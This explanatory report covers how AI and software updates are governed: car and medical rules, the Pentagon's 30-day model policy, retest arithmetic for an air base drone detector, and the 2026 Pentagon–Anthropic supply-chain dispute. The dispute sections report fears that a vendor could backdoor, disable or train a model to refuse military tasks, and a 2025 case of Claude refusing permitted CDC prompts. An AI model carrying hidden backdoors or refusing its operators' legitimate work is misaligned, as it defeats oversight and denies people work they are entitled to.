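Carmakers follow the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). It applies to updates made in the workshop as well as over the air, according to itemis, a software company. Manufacturers must record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, whether it affects the vehicle's legal approval, and confirmation that it passed its tests. Drivers must be able to learn before an update what it will change and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it worked.

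UL, a testing company, explains that inspectors can read an identification number from a car that shows which approved software it contains. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, adds that a car must be able to restore the previous version if an update fails. That protects a driver whose update stops halfway, but it would not necessarily help if an update installs correctly and makes the software worse.

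In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Vendors' ability to do this is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. In its briefing *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice of contractors to depend more on how often they can deliver updates.

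| | FDA change control plan | UN Regulation 156 | Pentagon AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI in medical devices | Vehicle software | The latest AI models the Pentagon buys |
| Before an update | Manufacturer tests it by methods the FDA has reviewed | Manufacturer tests it and checks its effect on the vehicle's approval | Vendor must be able to supply it within 30 days of public release |
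| Information for users | Required actions and changes to labelling | Purpose, changes, duration and result | Not specified |
| Return to the earlier version | Depends on the plan | After a failed update | Not specified |
| Local retest by the customer | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The memo treats military AI as a race. It argues that models are improving so quickly that forces using one from months ago could fall behind, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It also calls for feedback from operators within days. The argument for speed is fair for tools that people can easily check and stop using if they disappoint, like the cheap drones that Ukraine constantly upgrades. The memo goes further by listing testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and by creating a monthly board that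 can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Critics doubt that the Pentagon can evaluate models at that speed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that security authorisation alone can take 12 to 18 months. They would speed it up with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring, but keep a separate, independent test of what each new version can do. They argue that rushed evaluation could slow adoption, because operators avoid tools they do not trust. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, but the proposal would also remove one source of delay.

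In 2024 tests, Maven reportedly identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether later versions have closed that gap, because no independent results are public.

The 30-day rule requires vendors to be able to supply a new model within that time, but the memo does not order every unit to install it. The rule probably does not cover the air base's detector unless the detector uses a publicly released model.

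A later order partly takes the opposite approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, calls for the most advanced models available "without delay". Its text sets no one-month deadline, although Kane and Chaudhry describe it as another one-month mandate. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first. However, it also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon and Anthropic have disputed in court whether a vendor could alter a model already in use.

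The memorandum does not define "material modification", so contracts will have to. A definition that covered only new models would have missed all three of the 2025 faults in Claude.

The air base could borrow from each of these rules. Its contract might list the changes the vendor can make under agreed tests, as the FDA's plans do, and require a version number that anyone on shift can read, as the rules for cars do. It could also require the vendor to deliver new versions promptly but let the commander decide when to install them.

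### Installing at once or waiting for the retest

If the base installs every update on the day it arrives, it uses an untested version until the 20-day retest is finished:

Share of time on an untested version = length of retest ÷ time between updates

If a base takes 20 days to test each update but uses it in the meantime, updates every 60 days would leave it running a version it hasn't finished testing 33 per cent of the time (20 ÷ 60). With updates every 30 days, the share would be 67 per cent, or about 243 days a year. With updates every 20 days, the base would never use a version it had finished testing.

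If the base waits instead, it always has a tested version but goes without each correction for 20 days, so a newer version is available but unused for the same 33 or 67 per cent of the time. If updates came every 15 days, the base could not test them all one after another and would have to skip some.

A shorter retest helps under either policy. If the commander wants to install updates immediately but have the base run untested versions no more than 10 per cent of the time, the retest can take no more than six days. With a six-day retest, the oversight gap is 14 days per update.

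Otherwise, the choice should depend on how urgent the correction is. Let w be the number of percentage points by which the fault has lowered detection, and b the number by which a bad update would lower it further. The base will miss fewer drones on average by installing at once if:

Chance that the update is bad < w ÷ (w + b)

Suppose a new type of drone has cut detection from 95 to 85 per cent, and a bad update would cut it by another 20 points, to 65. The limit is 10 ÷ 30, or 33 per cent. This assumes that a bad update stays in place for the whole 20 days. If the base could notice the bad update and roll it back in five days, the update would do a quarter of the damage, equivalent to setting b at 5.

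| What the update corrects | Extra drones missed in 20 days of waiting | Install at once if the chance of a bad update is below | Same, with rollback in 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-point loss of detection | 5.7 | 33% | 67% |
| A 5-point loss | 2.9 | 20% | 50% |
| A 1-point loss | 0.6 | 5% | 17% |
| Nothing that affects detection | 0 | Never | Never |

Five days is a realistic time for detecting a serious failure and rolling back the update, if the base confirms every flight. A detector that finds only 65 per cent of drones will miss at least two of the first seven about three times out of four. Seven flights take two and a half days, and rollback takes two more.

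The base also needs to know how often updates are bad, which it can estimate only roughly from its own records. If two of the last 12 updates failed the retest, the best estimate is 17 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 45 per cent. Installing the correction for a 10-point loss at once is still justified when rollback is quick, since even 45 per cent is well below the limit of 67 per cent. For a 1-point loss, the limit equals the 17 per cent estimate, so the base may as well wait and find out whether the update is bad.

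The calculation counts only missed drones, not false alarms. It also leaves out security flaws that an intruder is already exploiting, which are usually a reason to install the update at once, and updates that stop the detector completely. The base would notice a stopped detector quickly, though, and could switch to sentries and radar.

With enough computing power, the base could avoid the choice by running both versions on the same sensor data. For a routine update, operators would see only the tested version's alerts while the base compared the two. In an emergency, they could see alerts from both. In the 200-recording example, each version missed ten drones but only two of them were the same, so together the versions would have found 99 per cent. But operators would have to handle more false alarms, perhaps twice as many.

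The commander should set the categories before an update arrives, because a vendor may call an update urgent to avoid supporting the old version. An emergency correction could be installed the same day, with sentries and radar as backup, and retested afterwards. A significant correction might get a five-day retest on the most important recordings, and all other updates would wait the full 20 days.

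The base should refuse an update that fails its retest, unless the version it already has is worse. After refusing, it can keep the old version until the vendor sends a better one, but only while the vendor still supports the old one. The contract should therefore guarantee support for the old version for at least two update cycles, or 120 days, so that the vendor has time to correct the new version and the base has time to retest it.

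## Losing or replacing a vendor

A vendor can go out of business, or a government can ban its product, even when a contract guarantees support for an old version. The customer may then have to replace the company it relied on for repairs, updates and records, sometimes with almost no notice.

Supply can end because the two sides fail to agree on new terms, the vendor withdraws the product or goes bankrupt, a government bans it, or someone disables it remotely. Where the model runs largely determines what the customer can still use afterwards.

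| How supply ends | Likely warning | Model on the customer's computers | Model on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement on new terms | Weeks or months | Runs until the licence ends | Stops when the contract ends |
| Vendor withdraws the product | Months, if the contract requires notice | Keeps running without corrections | Stops on the vendor's date |
| Vendor goes bankrupt | Little or none | Keeps running without corrections | Stops when nobody pays for the servers |
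| Government ban | None to six months | Still works, but the customer may not use it | Still works, but the customer has to disconnect it |
| Remote disabling | None | Stops only if the vendor has a way in | Stops at once |

Some patients have already lost the vendor of their implants. In 2019 the American company Second Sight stopped making its retinal implant, which gives blind people a limited form of artificial sight, and the next year it nearly went bankrupt. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had received the company's implants. Working implants continued to work, but users whose equipment broke might not be able to replace it.

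### The dispute over permitted uses of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude models from its systems. The Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

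In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

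The Pentagon argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal and that no company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

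A commander would understandably not want to call a vendor during an attack. Anthropic's warning about reliability was also useful, because a vendor should tell its customers what its model does badly. The Pentagon could have taken the warning seriously while rejecting the veto, because whether a model is fit for a task is a separate question from who decides whether to use it.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth formally designated the company a risk on 3 March.

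### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

A few days later Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the department. Only Davies could grant an exemption. Applicants had to show that a mission-critical activity had no viable alternative and submit a plan to reduce the risk.

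At the time, the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, so the users with the most sensitive work had no other vendor's model in place.

Some civilian agencies had no transition. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to identify what depended on the model and look for alternatives. An agency that already had a list of what depended on Claude could have started replacing the model.

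Many users did not want to switch. A Reuters report in Air Force Times quotes a contractor as saying that career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. The contractor considered Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in tools such as Excel. Others deliberately delayed the change, and one federal agency's chief information officer was betting on a settlement before the deadline.

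Replacing Claude was difficult partly because people had built other tools with it. According to one of Reuters' sources, Palantir's Maven used prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, so Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of its own software. Developers elsewhere stood to lose the agents (AI programs that carry out a series of steps) they had created to sort through data.

One contractor said that recertifying systems for military use after a replacement could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, estimated that replacing an existing system with a new one would take 12 to 18 months. The higher figure is plausible for a new vendor, since the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret facility clearance.

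The 180 days ran out in early September. In October a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Shortly before, the BBC had reported that Claude was still in Maven. Both accounts could be accurate if Palantir finished its work in between, or if the department did not count software that contained Claude but no longer used it.

The removal thus took about seven months, less than Saunders' lower estimate. This doesn't contradict him, because his estimate was for certifying a replacement. A department can stop using a product at any time if it accepts doing some of the work by hand. The spokesperson's statement did not cover how many of Claude's tasks another model had taken over, or how well it did them.

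### Whether Anthropic could alter a deployed model

Michael set out the technical reasons for the ban in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system).

Anthropic denied having any such access. It told the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified military networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company also denied having a "kill switch" or being able to see how the Pentagon used the model.

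The government did not rebut this evidence in the California case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic only hands over the model and cannot see what users type. The model does not change until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement before use, without Anthropic's supervision. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

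The D.C. Circuit had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker expected the technical case for the ban to fail if the judges accepted the evidence about deployed models. But in September the majority relied on what happens before delivery, when Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

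The DC Circuit majority feared that Anthropic would build a restriction from its contract into the model. A defence system that relied on Claude might then "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The opinion also noted that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The California order describes one such case in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

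The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic cannot switch off a delivered copy of Claude but could train the next version to refuse something the current one does. The Pentagon could avoid such a change by keeping the current version, but it would then give up later improvements, and it wants new models within 30 days of release.

Testing would address part of the majority's concern. The Pentagon could check each new version for refusals and keep using the old one while it argued with the vendor. But even a few hundred test prompts could miss a refusal that appears only in a rare situation, such as one particular type of strike. The California court found no explanation in the government's record of why such testing would be insufficient.

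### Opposite rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The definitions in those laws are similar but not identical:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
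| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Does it require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found the government's conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security just days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also stressed that the Pentagon was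 free to choose another vendor.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the question under section 4713 was what the company did to the product, regardless of its reasons. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252.

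The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one by one, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon had skipped the usual advance notice. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), the company did not receive the supporting determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The majority considered any error harmless because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and had not changed Hegseth's mind.

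Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next contractor would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the ruling could reach ordinary commercial features, because a company that can cut off a customer for not paying can "deny" access and a developer who can push updates can "manipulate" an application. This is a lawyer's reading of how broadly the words could apply, and the article gives no example of the government using them against such companies. Under that reading, the ruling could also cover the air base's vendor, which sends an update every 60 days.

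The two rulings leave the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work, but the D.C. ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. The D.C. case is not over, because Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

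A customer that has to plan for next year cannot wait for the appeals. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The court gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the military's control over its AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon's users will have spent months without Claude.

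### Claims of a kill switch in the F-35

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, European politicians and commentators asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to other countries. The US office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence and the Swiss defence ministry also denied that it could be disabled remotely.

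Nobody has published evidence that a switch exists, but most buyers can't rule one out because they don't have the aircraft's full source code.

The United States would hardly need a kill switch to weaken an ally's F-35 fleet, because most allies depend on it for software updates, many spare parts and the mission data files that help the aircraft recognise threats such as enemy radars. Without new files, an F-35 would still fly, but it would gradually get worse at identifying new threats. Maintenance problems that US units already have would also be harder for the ally to solve. How long an ally could keep its fleet effective is uncertain, since the United States has not yet cut off a country that flies the aircraft.

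### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A vendor that hosts a model on its own servers can shut it off, and a government can order the vendor to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It presumably could not tell quickly enough which users were foreign nationals.

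CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government later lifted the restrictions. American customers had also lost access to the models, although the order was not about them. A cyber law expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* thought that AI companies might become less willing to cooperate with government testing if it could lead to such drastic action.

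Anthropic acted differently in the two cases because the models were in different places. It could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer remotely, whereas the Pentagon had to remove its own copies of Claude. A customer that cannot tolerate a sudden interruption should therefore prefer a model on its own computers, even though it then has to maintain them.

### Several suppliers, replaceable models and fallback procedures

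Having more than one supplier is the obvious precaution, and a senior Pentagon official told Reuters that developers should not rely on a single tool. But a second supplier adds testing and training time. Suppose the air base kept a second detector from another vendor, which also sent an update every 60 days. Retests would take 40 days in every 60 instead of 20. If all the operators spent an extra month learning the second detector and an extra five days on each of its updates, the share of operators both qualified and current would be (1 − 5/24) × (1 − 10/60), or 66 per cent. The base would have about 26 posts with such an operator instead of 31.

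The base could save money by training the operators of only ten posts on both detectors. On average, it would then have about one fewer qualified post. If the main vendor disappeared, about seven posts would have an operator ready to use the other detector that day.

A second supplier is much less useful if it is likely to fail at the same time as the first. Both may rent the same servers, build on the same underlying model or answer to the same government. A European air force with two American vendors would have little protection against an order like the one that stopped Fable 5.

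Another precaution is to make the model replaceable by having the customer own the software layer that connects it to the rest of the system. Any vendor's model has to work with that layer. At the air base, the layer would send sensor data to whichever detector was installed and show its output as alerts in a fixed format. The base would own the screens, alert thresholds, logs and recordings. The aim is "decision sovereignty", meaning that the customer, not the vendor, controls how a model's outputs lead to decisions.

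Maven shows how hard it is to keep such a layer independent of the model. Palantir's software already stood between Claude and its military users, but the software's prompts and workflows came from Claude Code, and the Pentagon depended on Palantir to change them. A drone detector would be easier to replace than a language model because its outputs are simpler, but an 80 per cent confidence score may not mean the same thing on a new detector, so the base would have to set its alert threshold again.

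Owning the layer also doesn't give the customer control over what a model has learned to refuse or ignore; it only lets the customer send the task to a different model. To change the model itself, the customer needs the rights and data required for repair. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflicted Pentagon strategy for acquiring such rights in AI.

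The vendor's 20 customer bases could share one layer and the engineers who maintain it. The bases would have to agree on a common format, which might leave out useful features that only one vendor offers.

A contract can also require the vendor to place the model, its training data and its tools in escrow with a third party, who releases them if the vendor fails. Escrow protects against bankruptcy but not against a ban, and the customer would still need people who could run and retrain the model. A transition clause could oblige a departing vendor to keep the system running for six months and help its successor. A clause agreed in advance would be more dependable than making demands afterwards, as Hegseth did when he demanded six months of continued service from Anthropic in a social media post, and as Trump did when he threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help.

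Fallback procedures help however a vendor is lost, because they do not depend on any AI vendor. The air base already has sentries and radar, but it expects to use them for about 52 days a year while the vendor repairs faults. If replacing the vendor took 16 months, the base would need them continuously for more than nine times as long. If the base runs shifts with the detector switched off to check operators' skills, it can also find out how many drones the sentries catch and how many people they need.

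### How long the air base would need to switch

A new detector needs a 20-day local retest, and the operators need to qualify on it. Training takes much longer than the retest:

Time to requalify = length of the course × number of groups

With 40 operators and ten training places, the base has to train four groups one after another. Requalification takes 16 months if each group takes the full four-month course, or four months if operators can take a one-month conversion course instead.

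During either period, the number of posts ready for the new detector rises from 0 to 10, 20 and then 30 as each group finishes, and averages 15. The monitoring gap therefore averages 25 posts, but it lasts four times as long with the full course.

Two-thirds of the operators will also reach the end of their 24-month postings within 16 months. The base should first train newcomers and the operators with the longest left to serve. It would then have about 30 qualified posts after 12 months and 33, its normal level, after 16. If it started with the ten operators closest to leaving, most would be gone before the course ended and the rest within two months of finishing it.

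Suppose a government gives the base 180 days to replace its vendor, the same deadline the Pentagon gave its own units. The table shows how many operators could be ready by then if the new detector arrived on the first day and passed its retest before training began.

| Course | Training places | Time to requalify 40 operators | Operators ready after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 | 16 months | 10 |
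| 4 months | 20 | 8 months | 20 |
| 4 months | 40 | 4 months | 40 |
| 2 months | 10 | 8 months | 20 |
| 1 month | 10 | 4 months | 40 |

Even with the conversion course, the retest and training take about 142 days, which leaves 38 days to choose a vendor, sign a contract, install the equipment and obtain security authorisation. If authorisation took the 12 to 18 months that Saunders estimated, the base would miss the deadline however quickly it trained its operators.

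A conversion course is realistic only if much of the job stays the same. Keeping it the same is probably the greatest benefit of a layer that the base owns, because operators would keep their screens and procedures and would only need to learn how the new model fails. The base should still end the course with a seeded-error test, in case operators keep watching for the old detector's errors.

The 20-day retest also depends on the base having its own recordings. If the old vendor kept them, the base would have to collect 200 new ones, which would take ten weeks at 20 confirmed flights a week.
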